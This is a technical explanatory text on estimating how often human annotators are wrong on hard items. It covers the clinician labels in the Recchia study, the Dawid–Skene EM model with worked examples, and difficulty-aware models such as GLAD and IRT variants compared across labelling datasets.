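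The medical labels that Recchia and colleagues collected give more evidence of this leaning. Two clinicians answered each of the original 319 five-choice questions after being shown GPT-4's long answer. They could look things up, and reported a median of 29 minutes per question. One of them, an international medical resident, answered the whole set and chose the key's answer 52% of the time, well above the 20% expected from guessing. But this clinician chose the same answer as GPT-4 on about 201 questions, and GPT-4 was right on only 64 of the 319. If the key is correct, the clinician must have agreed with at least 137 of GPT-4's 255 wrong answers, or 54%.

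Halfway through, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. The resident's agreement with GPT-4 then fell from 69% to 58%, and agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The doctors who gave the second set of answers showed no noticeable change. The warning didn't make any question easier, so some of the resident's earlier errors probably came from trusting the model too much.

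Describing the error in an answer is also harder than noticing that there is one. People judged 92% of the arguments about programs correctly, but they described the error recorded in the dataset for only 60% of the flawed arguments. In a harder version of the task, where the arguments reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, people described the recorded error only 26% of the time. Guessing would almost never produce the right description, so the 26% can't be compared with the 50% chance level in the other tasks. A language model decided whether two descriptions matched, and some of the mismatches may be legitimate differences of opinion about which error matters.

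The table doesn't show how error changes with difficulty, because each row has different people, subjects and items. A better study would give the same people items from one subject, with each item's difficulty fixed beforehand. The comparison with models is clearer, because the models did the same tasks as the people. In the conference version of the work, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) report that the best model they tested scored far above the clinician on the medical answers and about level with people on programs, law, Lojban and surgery. Newer models have since overtaken all the models they tested.

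### Why data are scarce on the hardest items

To measure how often people are wrong, researchers need an answer key that is right more often than the people are. Almost any competent person can write one for easy items. On the hardest items, the people writing the key are close to the limit of their own ability, and their errors can make the items look harder than they are or hide the difficulty completely. Suppose an annotator and a key are each right on 90% of some two-choice items. If their errors are independent, they agree on 82% of the items, and the annotator appears to have an error rate of 18% instead of 10%. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every item, and the annotator appears to be perfect.

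On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither of the two clinicians chose the key's answer. These questions may have been too hard for both clinicians, or the key may have been wrong. Some may also reflect differences in practice between Britain, where most of the clinicians worked, and the United States, where the questions came from. Recchia and colleagues could not tell which explanation applied, so they marked the 97 as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222. Because the resident had by definition missed the key on all 97, leaving them out raises the resident's agreement with the key from 52% to 75%. The resident's measured error rate is therefore 48% with the disputed questions and 25% without them. The work took about 300 hours of clinicians' time.

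The same thing happened with the sentences about law, surgery and Lojban. When only one reviewer objected to a sentence, the researchers labelled it ambiguous and left it out of the scoring. That removed about 18% of the sentences, including 479 of the 2,383 on surgery. This was a reasonable way to get a trustworthy answer key, but sentences that experts disagree on are probably harder than average. The accuracies of about 90% in the table cover only the remaining sentences, and would probably be lower on the full set.

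Where possible, it helps to take the answer key from something other than human opinion. Cameras can provide it for umpires' calls, and test cases can provide it for programs. A parser, a program that checks grammar, provided it for the Lojban questions, but the second reviewer still disputed 18 of the 48 because Lojban speakers disagree about some of the rules.

Another method is to start from a correct solution and plant an error in it. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-4 insert errors into expert solutions to mathematical and scientific problems, then checked each error by hand. Only 95 of 187 problems passed the check, partly because some of the original data contained mistakes. In four of the altered solutions, the final answer was still correct. Another drawback is that planted errors may not resemble those a capable system would make by itself.

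Recchia and colleagues also used GPQA, a more demanding set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry that are meant to be hard to answer even with a search engine. Twenty experts, 17 of them with relevant doctorates, reviewed correct solutions and rewrote false ones so that a non-expert with internet access might believe them. The experts disagreed with the original authors about seven of the 198 questions. Recchia and colleagues have no measurements of human accuracy for these solutions or for the mathematical ones with planted errors. They had a language model compare each false solution with the correct one and locate the first error, which doesn't measure how often a person would be fooled.

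Long tasks have the same gap. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only 5 of those 31. The other 26 times are someone's estimate of how long the task should take. In March, METR (2026) noted that its tasks run from one second to more than 20 hours, with none above 30 hours, and named the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in its results. The five measured times are averages over successful attempts, where there were any, and do not show what proportion of people fail at a day-long task.

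## The Dawid–Skene model: estimating annotators' error rates without an answer key

An answer key for hard items is expensive to make and may be wrong. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates without one, using only several people's answers to the same questions. The paper was about patient records, where many entries depend on a clinician's judgement and nobody can look up the "true" entry afterwards.

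Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, describe the data from the 1979 paper. Five anaesthetists used a four-point scale to rate the health of 45 patients before an operation, working from a standard form for each patient. One anaesthetist rated every patient three times, several weeks apart, and the other four did so once, giving seven ratings per patient and 315 in total.

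### Confusion matrices

A *confusion matrix* is a table of how often an annotator gives each label for each true label. For annotator $i$, its entries are

$$T^{(i)}_{kl} = P(\text{annotator } i \text{ answers } l \mid \text{the true label is } k)$$

Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal holds the chances of a correct answer. The same kind of table describes class-dependent noise, except that here each annotator has a separate one.

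The *Dawid–Skene model* estimates all these matrices and the true labels together. In *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels*, Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) identify the model's key assumption as independence, meaning that among items with the same true label, one annotator's answer gives no information about another's. The model also assumes that an annotator has the same chance of each error on every item of a class, so it has no term for difficulty.

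With two classes, "yes" and "no", two numbers determine an annotator's matrix. *Sensitivity* is the chance of answering "yes" when the true label is "yes", and *specificity* is the chance of answering "no" when the true label is "no". The clerk who mislabels 15% of spam and 1% of genuine mail has a sensitivity to spam of 85% and a specificity of 99%.

The *one-coin* version uses a single number per annotator, the chance $p_i$ of a correct answer whatever the true label:

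$$T^{(i)} = \begin{pmatrix} p_i & 1-p_i \\ 1-p_i & p_i \end{pmatrix}$$

Gao and Zhou (2013) explain in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* that the one-coin model gets its name from treating every annotator as a biased coin. A single accuracy for each annotator is easier to estimate than a matrix of error rates, but it doesn't show the direction of the annotator's errors. In a follow-up that Skene co-wrote, *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments*, Wilson, Williams and colleagues (1980) had ten anaesthetists judge 200 patients and placed each anaesthetist on a scale from optimism to pessimism. An optimist and a pessimist can have the same accuracy, in which case the one-coin model could not distinguish them.

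### Expectation–maximization

*Expectation–maximization* (EM) estimates the true labels and the annotators' error rates together when neither is known. It starts with a guess at the true labels, counts each annotator's errors against that guess, and uses the resulting error rates to work out which labels are probably true. It then repeats the two calculations with the updated labels. Dawid and Skene describe it in their abstract as a "slow but sure" route to the maximum likelihood estimates, the values that make the observed labels most probable.

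The guess is usually the majority vote, which *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Lloyd's Algorithm and its Variants* (2016) describes as a natural and common starting point. Let $q_{jk}$ be the current probability that item $j$ has true label $k$. It starts at 1 for the label with the most votes and 0 for every other label.

The *maximization step* estimates the matrices by counting, with $q_{jk}$ standing in for the unknown true labels. If $Y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gave item $j$, then

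$$T^{(i)}_{kl} = \frac{\sum_{j:\,Y_{ij}=l} q_{jk}}{\sum_{j} q_{jk}}$$

where both sums run over the items that annotator $i$ labelled. The frequency $w_k$ of each class is the average of $q_{jk}$ over all items.

The *expectation step* uses Bayes' rule to recompute the probability of each true label:

$$q_{jk} = \frac{w_k \prod_i T^{(i)}_{k,Y_{ij}}}{\sum_m w_m \prod_i T^{(i)}_{m,Y_{ij}}}$$

The new probabilities go back into the maximization step, and the two steps alternate until the numbers stop changing.

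### One round by hand

Suppose Dina, Emil and Fay look at eight photographs and say whether each one shows a bird. The last column gives the result of one round of EM with the one-coin model.

| Photograph | Dina | Emil | Fay | Majority | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 99.3% |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 99.3% |
| 3 | no | no | no | no | 99.3% |
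| 4 | no | no | no | no | 99.3% |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes | 75.0% |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no | 75.0% |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | yes | 94.2% |
| 8 | no | no | yes | no | 94.2% |

We begin by treating the majority labels as true. Dina and Emil each agree with the majority on seven of the eight photographs, so their estimated accuracy is 87.5%, or odds of 7 to 1. Fay agrees on six, which gives 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The majority label is "yes" for half of the photographs, so the two classes are equally frequent and $w_k$ cancels out.

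Next we recompute the label probabilities. Each vote for a label multiplies its odds by the voter's odds of being right, and each vote against divides them. On photograph 5, Emil and Fay outvote Dina, so the odds that it shows a bird are

$$\frac{7 \times 3}{7} = 3$$

or 75%. On photograph 7, Dina and Emil outvote Fay, and the odds are $7 \times 7 / 3 \approx 16.3$, or 94.2%. On the unanimous photographs, the odds are $7 \times 7 \times 3 = 147$. The majority treated every 2–1 vote alike, but EM now gives Fay's dissent less weight than Dina's or Emil's.

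The second round starts by estimating the accuracies again. Dina was probably right on the four unanimous photographs and on the two where Fay dissented, has a 75% chance of having been right on photograph 6, and only a 25% chance on photograph 5:

$$\frac{4(0.993) + 2(0.942) + 0.75 + 0.25}{8} \approx 0.857$$

Emil's estimated accuracy is the same, and Fay's falls to 69.9%. After more rounds, the estimates settle at 85.4% for Dina and Emil and 67.7% for Fay, and the majority's chance of being right on photographs 5 and 6 settles at 68%.

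The full model becomes overconfident with so few photographs. Dina never said "yes" to a photograph that the majority considered birdless, so the first count puts her chance of that mistake at exactly zero. Every photograph she labels "yes" is then calculated to show a bird with certainty, and no later round can change this, because the calculation multiplies the probability of no bird by zero. Gao and Zhou prevent this in the one-coin model by keeping the accuracies a small distance away from 0 and 1. Pullin and colleagues instead use mild prior assumptions, roughly equivalent to eight earlier labels for each true class, 60% of them correct.

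With larger datasets, the estimated error rates can still differ greatly from those based on the majority vote. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, analysed the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists had looked for pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lungs. If the majority opinion was always right, they had missed 14.5%, 25.0% and 15.8% of the cases respectively. The maximum likelihood estimates were 23.5%, 35.6% and 25.1%. The majority-based rates are lower partly because they leave out men whose condition two of the three radiologists overlooked. The maximum likelihood estimates are imprecise, with standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, because few of the men had the condition.

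### Enough annotators, and the mirror solution

Without an answer key, the only evidence for estimating the model's unknowns is the pattern of agreement between annotators. For two classes and $R$ annotators, Walter and Irwig count $2R + 1$ unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each annotator, and the frequency of the "yes" class. The votes on an item can form $2^R$ patterns, whose frequencies must add up to 1, so the data supply $2^R - 1$ independent numbers.

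| Annotators | Unknowns | Independent numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

The model therefore needs at least three annotators, and Walter and Irwig find the same minimum for any number of classes. With exactly three annotators and two classes, the data provide only as many independent numbers as there are unknowns, so none are left to test whether the model is right. Adding a fourth annotator leaves six for that test.

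Three annotators are not enough to estimate error rates without an answer key if one of them guesses. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty*, give the example of an annotator with 40% sensitivity and 60% specificity, who says "yes" to 40% of the items whatever the true label. These answers carry no information about the true labels, so only two informative annotators remain.

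Even with plenty of good annotators, there is always a second solution, in which everyone is usually wrong. For the bird photographs, we get it by reversing all the true labels and replacing each accuracy $p_i$ with $1 - p_i$. Dina and Emil are then right 15% of the time and Fay 32%, and photographs 1 and 2 show no bird, although all three annotators reported one. This mirror solution makes the observed votes exactly as probable as the original does, and adding more photographs would not change that.

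Choosing between them requires an outside assumption. Gao and Zhou choose the solution in which the annotators' average accuracy is above one half. With more classes there are more ways to swap the labels, 24 for a four-point scale. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Spectral Methods Meet EM*, divide the annotators into three groups and assume that, on average within each group, the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one. Starting EM from majority votes similarly assumes that the most popular answers are mostly right.

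This assumption is reasonable for most labelling projects, but it concerns the average over all items. Annotators like Supervisor B are right on 80% of items overall but only 45% of the hard ones. For the 300 hard items alone, the mirror solution would be slightly closer to the truth. The model can't use one solution for the easy items and its mirror image for the hard ones, because it can't tell which items are hard.

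EM can also stop at an inferior solution that no small change would improve. Zhang and colleagues show that different starting points can lead to different solutions of this kind. To address this, they calculate a rough first estimate of the matrices from how often the three groups' answers occur together, then refine it with EM.

### What the missing difficulty term costs

Suppose five annotators resemble Supervisor B. Each is right on 95% of the 700 easy items and 45% of the 300 hard ones, and their errors are independent within each set of items. "Yes" and "no" are equally common among the true labels, and annotators mistake each for the other equally often. We give the one-coin model the true average accuracy of 80%, so it only has to estimate the labels.

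An accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Every vote for a label therefore multiplies its odds by 4, and every vote against it divides them by 4:

- For a 5–0 vote, the odds that the majority is right are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ to 1, or 99.9%.
- For a 4–1 vote, they are $4^4/4 = 64$ to 1, or 98.5%.
- For a 3–2 vote, they are $4^3/4^2 = 4$ to 1, or 80%.

To find out how often the majority is really right, we have to treat the easy and hard items separately. Take the 4–1 votes. There are five ways to choose the one dissenter, so the expected number of items on which four annotators are right and one is wrong is

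$$700 \times 5(0.95)^4(0.05) + 300 \times 5(0.45)^4(0.55) \approx 142.5 + 33.8 = 176.4$$

and the number on which four are wrong and one is right is

$$700 \times 5(0.95)(0.05)^4 + 300 \times 5(0.45)(0.55)^4 \approx 0.02 + 61.8 = 61.8$$

So the majority is right on 176.4 of about 238.2 items, or 74%. The same calculation for the other votes gives the rest of the table.

| Vote | Items | Majority right | Majority wrong | True rate | Model's confidence |
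|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 562 | 547 | 15 | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 4–1 | 238 | 176 | 62 | 74% | 98.5% |
| 3–2 | 200 | 98 | 102 | 49% | 80% |

The model predicts that about 44 of the 1,000 majority labels are wrong, but 179 actually are. Its confidence would be exactly right for five annotators like Supervisor A.

The discrepancy arises because a split vote is evidence that the item is hard. These annotators rarely split 3–2 on an easy item, so about 184 of the 200 items with such a vote are hard, and on hard items each annotator is right slightly less than half the time. The model assumes 80% accuracy on every item, so it attributes the split to two annotators both erring by chance and gives the other three votes the same weight as on any other item.

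In this example, the model chooses the same labels as a simple majority vote because all five annotators are equally accurate, but the probabilities it assigns to those labels are inaccurate. Suppose someone keeps only the labels to which the model gives a probability of at least 95%. That would discard the 3–2 votes and keep about 800 items. The model's probabilities imply that 4 of these are mislabelled, but 77 are, and nearly all of those are hard items.

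The results are worse if the model must also estimate the annotators' accuracy. Two annotators like B are both wrong on about 9.3% of the items, because their errors fall mainly on the same 300. If their errors were independent over the whole set, this would be 4%. Walter and Irwig warned of this effect in 1988. Some patients are easy to diagnose and others have borderline disease, so clinicians tend to err on the same patients, and the model counts their agreement on wrong diagnoses as evidence of accuracy. With the votes in the table and a single accuracy for all five annotators, EM estimates that accuracy at 86.7% instead of 80%. The probability the model assigns to a 3–2 majority being correct then rises to 86.7%, although such majorities are still correct only 49% of the time.

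Researchers can detect the problem without an answer key. Five independent annotators with 80% accuracy should be unanimous on about 328 of 1,000 items, but these five are unanimous on 562. They also produce fewer 4–1 and 3–2 votes than the model predicts. Han and colleagues found this kind of misfit in real labels for dental X-rays and for textual entailment, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With only three annotators, however, the votes contain no spare information for checking the full model. Walter and Irwig add that the test may have little power to detect dependence between annotators, and that a poor fit can have other causes.

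The same caution applies to the anaesthetists' data. When Pullin and colleagues refitted the model, it gave one category a probability close to 1 for 40 of the 45 patients. Those probabilities depend on the assumptions that all patients in a category are equally easy to rate and that one anaesthetist's three readings of a form are independent evidence. But an anaesthetist who finds a form misleading once may well find it misleading again. There are also few ratings for the number of unknowns. Walter and Irwig count 63 unknowns, so there are five ratings for each. They report that Dawid and Skene tested the stability of their estimates by leaving out some of the anaesthetists and patients.

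### What the model still does well

*Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) describes the Dawid–Skene model as a simplified version of reality that has nonetheless been a workhorse for combining labels from many people. Much of its usefulness comes from handling annotators of uneven quality. Suppose that one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others 60% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is right on

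$$0.9(0.6)^2 + 2(0.9)(0.6)(0.4) + 0.1(0.6)^2 = 0.792$$

of the items, so it does worse than the best annotator alone. The one-coin model, once it has good estimates of the three accuracies, gives the best annotator odds of 9 to 1. The other two have odds of 1.5 to 1 each, or 2.25 to 1 when they agree, so they can never outvote the best one, and the model's labels are 90% accurate. Gao and Zhou construct a more extreme case in which most annotators guess at random. Majority voting then goes on making errors however many annotators there are, while the error of the Dawid–Skene estimates shrinks exponentially. But they also warn that majority voting is more robust when the model's assumptions are false.

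The full matrices help with classes that people easily confuse. For example, annotators might label 30% of trucks as "automobile" but only 2% of automobiles as "truck". If trucks and automobiles are equally common, the answer "truck" favours a truck by $0.70/0.02 = 35$ to 1, while the answer "automobile" favours an automobile by only $0.98/0.30 \approx 3.3$ to 1. When two of these annotators say "automobile" and a third says "truck", the odds of a truck are about $35/3.3^2$, or 3.3 to 1. The model therefore labels the item a truck, against the majority, and if its assumptions hold, that label will be right 77% of the time.

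In the anaesthetists' data, too, most of the estimated errors are confusions between neighbouring points on the scale. Pullin and colleagues compared the full model with a simpler one that treats all wrong categories as equally likely. They mildly prefer the simpler model in their text, but in their printed results the full model predicted the ratings of left-out patients better, by 11.7 units of log-likelihood (standard error 3.2).

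They also fitted the model to the judgements of five dentists who looked for tooth decay using only X-rays. Four of the dentists were very good at recognising healthy teeth but missed more of the decay. The fifth was much better at finding decay than at recognising healthy teeth, and on 789 teeth was the only one to report decay. A one-coin model could only describe this dentist as less accurate, and would give the same weight to the verdicts "healthy" and "decayed". A model with a full matrix gives little weight to a lone report of decay from this dentist, but a lot to a verdict of "healthy".

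Several later models include each item's difficulty as well as the differences between annotators. They must estimate many more unknowns from the same votes, and *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes that it is unclear whether the votes can determine them all.

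## Models that estimate item difficulty together with the true labels

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on every item of a class, so it is overconfident when split votes come mainly from hard items. In *Whose Vote Should Count More*, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009) proposed GLAD ("Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties"), which also gives each item a difficulty. To their knowledge, it was the first model to estimate true labels, annotators' abilities and item difficulties together without an answer key.

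### GLAD's curve

GLAD applies to items with two possible answers. Annotator $i$ has an ability $\alpha_i$, and item $j$ has an *inverse difficulty* $\beta_j$, a positive number that is larger for easier items. The log-odds of a correct label are the product of the two:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})} = \alpha_i\beta_j, \qquad\text{or}\qquad P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}$$

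For annotators with abilities of 1 and 3, this gives the following chances of a correct label:

| Inverse difficulty | Ability 1 | Ability 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 65% |
| 0 (infinitely hard) | 50% | 50% |

As items become harder, both annotators approach 50% accuracy and the difference between them disappears. In the Rasch model, by contrast, which subtracts difficulty from ability, a two-logit gap between annotators stays the same on every item.

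The two models can therefore make different predictions. Suppose a professional translator judges 99.7% of menu translations and 95% of contract translations correctly, and someone with school French judges 95% of the menus correctly. The Rasch model predicts that the second person will judge 52% of the contracts correctly, while GLAD predicts 82%. The Rasch prediction seems more realistic, because contracts are hard for a beginner but not for a professional. GLAD suits blurred photographs better, since skill makes little difference to how accurately people label them.

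Wullschleger and colleagues object to GLAD's use of the word "difficulty". In item response theory, difficulty moves the curve sideways and discrimination changes its slope. GLAD's $\beta_j$ only changes the slope, so GLAD is the two-parameter model with every difficulty fixed at zero.

GLAD also never predicts an accuracy below one half for an annotator who is better than chance, because the product of two positive numbers is positive. It allows negative abilities for annotators who misunderstand the instructions or give wrong answers on purpose, but it then predicts an accuracy below one half on every item. GLAD therefore can't reproduce the pattern of Supervisor B, who is right on 95% of easy items and 45% of hard ones. The closest it can get on the hard items is 50%.

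That is still a large improvement on having no difficulty term. In the previous section's example, the majority vote of five annotators like B is wrong on 179 of 1,000 items. Given their votes and an accuracy of 80% on every item, the one-coin Dawid–Skene model predicts only about 44 wrong majorities. Given the same votes, a model with 95% accuracy on the easy items and 50% on the hard ones predicts about 150. It also predicts almost exactly the right mix of votes, with 560 unanimous items compared with the 562 expected from these annotators.

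The model misses the other 29 or so errors because these annotators do slightly worse than chance on the hard items. No one could tell this from the votes. If the annotators were right on 55% of the hard items instead of 45%, the expected numbers of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes would be the same, but only 123 majorities would be wrong.

### How GLAD estimates its unknowns

Whitehill and colleagues fit GLAD by expectation–maximization, as Dawid and Skene did for their model. The expectation step computes the probability of each true label from the current abilities and difficulties. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, the log-odds that the answer to item $j$ is "yes" are

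$$\beta_j\left(\sum_{i\,:\,\text{yes}}\alpha_i - \sum_{i\,:\,\text{no}}\alpha_i\right)$$

where the sums run over the annotators who gave each answer.

The maximization step then adjusts the abilities and difficulties to fit the new label probabilities. Counting is no longer enough, because each ability affects the fit of many difficulties and vice versa. The program instead uses gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves all the numbers a little in the direction that improves the fit. If $c_{ij}$ is the current probability that annotator $i$ labelled item $j$ correctly, the slope for that annotator's ability is

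$$\sum_j \beta_j\left(c_{ij} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i\beta_j}}\right)$$

The bracket is the difference between how often the annotator seems to have been right and how often the model predicts they would be. The factor $\beta_j$ gives more weight to easy items, so a mistake on an item that nearly everybody gets right lowers an annotator's estimated ability much more than a mistake on a very hard one.

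In the formula for the label probabilities, the difficulty parameter $\beta_j$ multiplies the difference in total ability between the annotators who chose each label, so it can't change which label is more probable. For example, one annotator of ability 3 always outvotes two of ability 1, with a confidence of 73% when $\beta_j$ is 1 and 55% when it is 0.2. Difficulty therefore affects the chosen labels only indirectly, through the estimates of ability.

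In the Rasch model, an item's difficulty can change which label wins. Annotator $i$'s vote on item $j$ has a weight of $\theta_i - b_j$, the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty. Suppose two annotators of ability 1 disagree with one of ability 3. On an item of difficulty −2, the pair has a combined weight of 6 against 5, so the pair's label wins. On an item of difficulty 0, the pair has a combined weight of 2 against 3, so the abler annotator's label wins.

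Whitehill and colleagues also kept the estimates within reasonable limits by giving both ability and the logarithm of inverse difficulty a normal prior with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. With both at their prior means, an annotator labels an item correctly 94% of the time. If the true labels of a few items are known, the program can hold them fixed, which may improve its other estimates.

The method is fast, taking about 10 minutes to fit one million images on a single processor core. It also seems stable. Across 50 runs from random starting points on simulated data, the share of correct labels averaged 85.74%, with a standard deviation of 0.024 percentage points.

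### Tests of GLAD

To isolate the effect of difficulty, Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 annotators who labelled 1,000 images, half of them easy and half hard. Everyone labelled the easy images correctly. On the hard ones, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad annotators 54%. Majority voting mislabelled 11.2% of the images, Dawid–Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%.

The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but the two numbers are probably reversed. A majority vote of 50 annotators would make almost no errors if 48 of them were good. If 48 were bad, it would mislabel 10% or 11% of the images, which is close to the published figure.

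The Dawid–Skene model does worse than GLAD here because the bad annotators' correct labels on easy images make them look more reliable than they are on hard ones. Over all the images, good annotators are right 97.5% of the time and bad ones 77%, so a good annotator's vote should count about three times as much as a bad one's. On the hard images alone, the accuracies are 95% and 54%, so a good annotator's vote should count about 18 times as much. A model with a difficulty term can learn the larger ratio because it gives everyone a high probability of being right on easy images, so correct labels there barely raise its estimate of anyone's skill.

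This simulation favoured GLAD, since the labels on half of the images gave no information about which annotators were accurate. In another simulation, Whitehill and colleagues generated labels from the GLAD model, with 4 to 20 annotators. GLAD again beat majority voting, by the widest margin when there were few annotators. But about 16% of the abilities drawn from their distribution are negative, and majority voting cannot discount or reverse those annotators' votes.

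The tests with real people were small. In one, online workers sorted 100 computer-generated figures called Greebles into males, whose horns point up, and females, whose horns point down. With anywhere from two to eight labels per figure, GLAD was more accurate than majority voting.

In the other, 20 online workers judged whether each of 160 photographs of smiling faces showed a Duchenne smile, one that also uses the muscles around the eyes. Two certified experts provided the answer key. GLAD's labels matched the key on 78.1% of the photographs and the majority vote matched it on 71.9%, a difference of ten photographs. Answering "not Duchenne" every time would have matched it on 64%. The workers gave 3,572 labels, more than the 3,200 possible if each had labelled every photograph once, so some apparently labelled the same photograph more than once. GLAD, however, treats all labels as independent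 evidence.

Whitehill and colleagues also added up to 5,000 random labels to the smile data, which reduced GLAD's accuracy much less than the majority vote's. When they added up to 750 labels from simulated annotators who tended to give the wrong answer, the majority vote's accuracy fell steeply. GLAD estimated negative abilities for those annotators and reversed their votes.

GLAD cannot represent an annotator who leans towards one answer. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation*, point out that it forces each annotator's sensitivity and specificity on an item to be equal. When they ran GLAD on the smile photographs, which had about 12 labels each, it had the best overall score but identified only 62% of the Duchenne smiles, compared with 74% for a majority vote.

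The same limitation probably did more harm on a set of bird photographs with 39 labels each. The majority vote correctly labelled 56% of the photographs in the rarer class, Dawid–Skene 85% and GLAD only 40%. If most annotators tend to miss the rarer class, GLAD will estimate high abilities for them because they agree with one another. The Dawid–Skene model can learn that these annotators seldom report the rarer class by mistake, and so give more weight to their reports of it.

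### Adding two error rates per annotator

Han and colleagues combined the advantages of the two approaches. They gave each annotator $i$ two abilities, one for items whose true label is "yes" and one for items whose true label is "no". Each item $j$ has a difficulty $b_j$, a discrimination $a_j$ and a guessing floor $c_j$, as in the three-parameter model:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c_j + (1-c_j)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i^{k}-b_j)}}$$

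Here $\theta_i^{k}$, measured in logits, is the annotator's sensitivity if the true label is "yes" and specificity if it is "no". Setting every floor to 0, every discrimination to 1 and every difficulty to 0 gives the Dawid–Skene model.

A dentist might find 80% of the decayed teeth and recognise 95% of the healthy ones when the X-rays are of average difficulty. If the floor is 0 and the discrimination is 1, these figures fall to 47% and 81% for an X-ray that is 1.5 logits harder. The model can therefore predict that a competent annotator will usually be wrong about a particular item, which GLAD cannot do.

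Han and colleagues excluded the mirror solution by requiring each annotator's sensitivity and specificity to sum to more than 1 on an item of average difficulty. Random guessing gives a total of exactly 1, so the model still allows annotators who are arbitrarily close to guessing.

The model is *hierarchical*, so it also estimates how the annotators' abilities vary across the group. If an annotator has given only a few labels, the estimates for that person move towards the group average. The model is also *Bayesian*, so it gives a range of plausible values for each unknown rather than a single best value.

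Han and colleagues tested the models on the five dentists' judgements of about 4,000 X-rays and on a set of textual entailment judgements by online workers. They simulated new sets of labels from each fitted model and compared them with the real ones by counting the "yes" votes that each item received and that each annotator gave. They also measured how well each model predicted individual labels that had not been used to fit it.

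In both datasets, the Dawid–Skene model predicted too many items with a middling number of "yes" votes. The real votes were more often close to unanimous, as one would expect if many items were easy. Adding difficulty alone, or difficulty and discrimination, brought the predicted distribution much closer to the real one. Adding the guessing floor as well worked for the X-rays, but for the entailment data the model then predicted too few items with a middling count.

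The version with difficulty and discrimination but no guessing floor predicted individual labels best in both datasets. For the X-rays, the standard IRT models, which give each dentist a single ability, did much worse than versions that separate sensitivity from specificity. On the entailment data, none of the models reproduced the distribution of votes per item well. Han and colleagues attribute the noisier results to the larger number of workers, who each gave far fewer labels and included more people who answered carelessly.

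These tests measure how well each model describes people's votes, not how well it recovers the true labels. Wullschleger and colleagues also compared label recovery on the entailment data. Dawid–Skene scored 0.929 and a two-parameter IRT model with one ability per worker scored 0.926, a difference of about two sentence pairs in 720. Unlike the model of Han and colleagues, this IRT model didn't separate sensitivity from specificity, but the result suggests that leaving out item difficulty can distort the predicted votes while hardly changing the inferred labels.

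### Comparisons on many datasets

Wullschleger and colleagues compared six IRT models with established methods on six datasets that have answer keys. Three were the standard one-, two- and three-parameter models. The other three added the class corrections and tables of wrong classes described earlier. All six started from the majority vote, then alternated between estimating the labels and estimating the abilities and item properties.

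Without the answer key, these models generally recovered annotators' abilities better than item difficulties, discriminations or guessing floors. On CIFAR-10N, which has 50,000 photographs with three labels each, even the ability estimates didn't reliably match those made with the key.

More labels do not always solve this. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels per photograph, but the difficulties from the two- and three-parameter models matched poorly. The majority vote agrees with the key on 99.2% of these photographs, so fitting with or without the key should make little difference. The poor match suggests that the labels don't determine these difficulties well even when the answers are known. Such rare errors provide little information for distinguishing one easy photograph from another.

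Wullschleger and colleagues report F1 scores for the labels themselves. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its items that a method finds with the share of the method's labels for that class that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | GLAD | Best of six IRT models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals that look alike | 5 | 0.8115 | 0.8429 | 0.8236 | 0.8458 |
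| Music genres | 4 | 0.6935 | 0.7714 | 0.7875 | 0.7956 |
| Film-review sentiment | 6 | 0.8891 | 0.9151 | 0.9175 | 0.9184 |
| Textual entailment | 10 | 0.9167 | 0.9291 | 0.9264 | 0.9305 |
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 51 | 0.9925 | 0.9929 | 0.9924 | 0.9928 |
| CIFAR-10N photographs | 3 | 0.9116 | 0.9079 | 0.9117 | 0.9151 |

An IRT model had the best score on four of the six datasets, but its lead over the best non-IRT model was at most 0.0034. The comparison also favors IRT, because the last column shows the best of six models, chosen after the results were known. On the music dataset, MACE scored highest, at 0.7979. It has no item difficulties and assumes that annotators either know the answer or label without regard to it.

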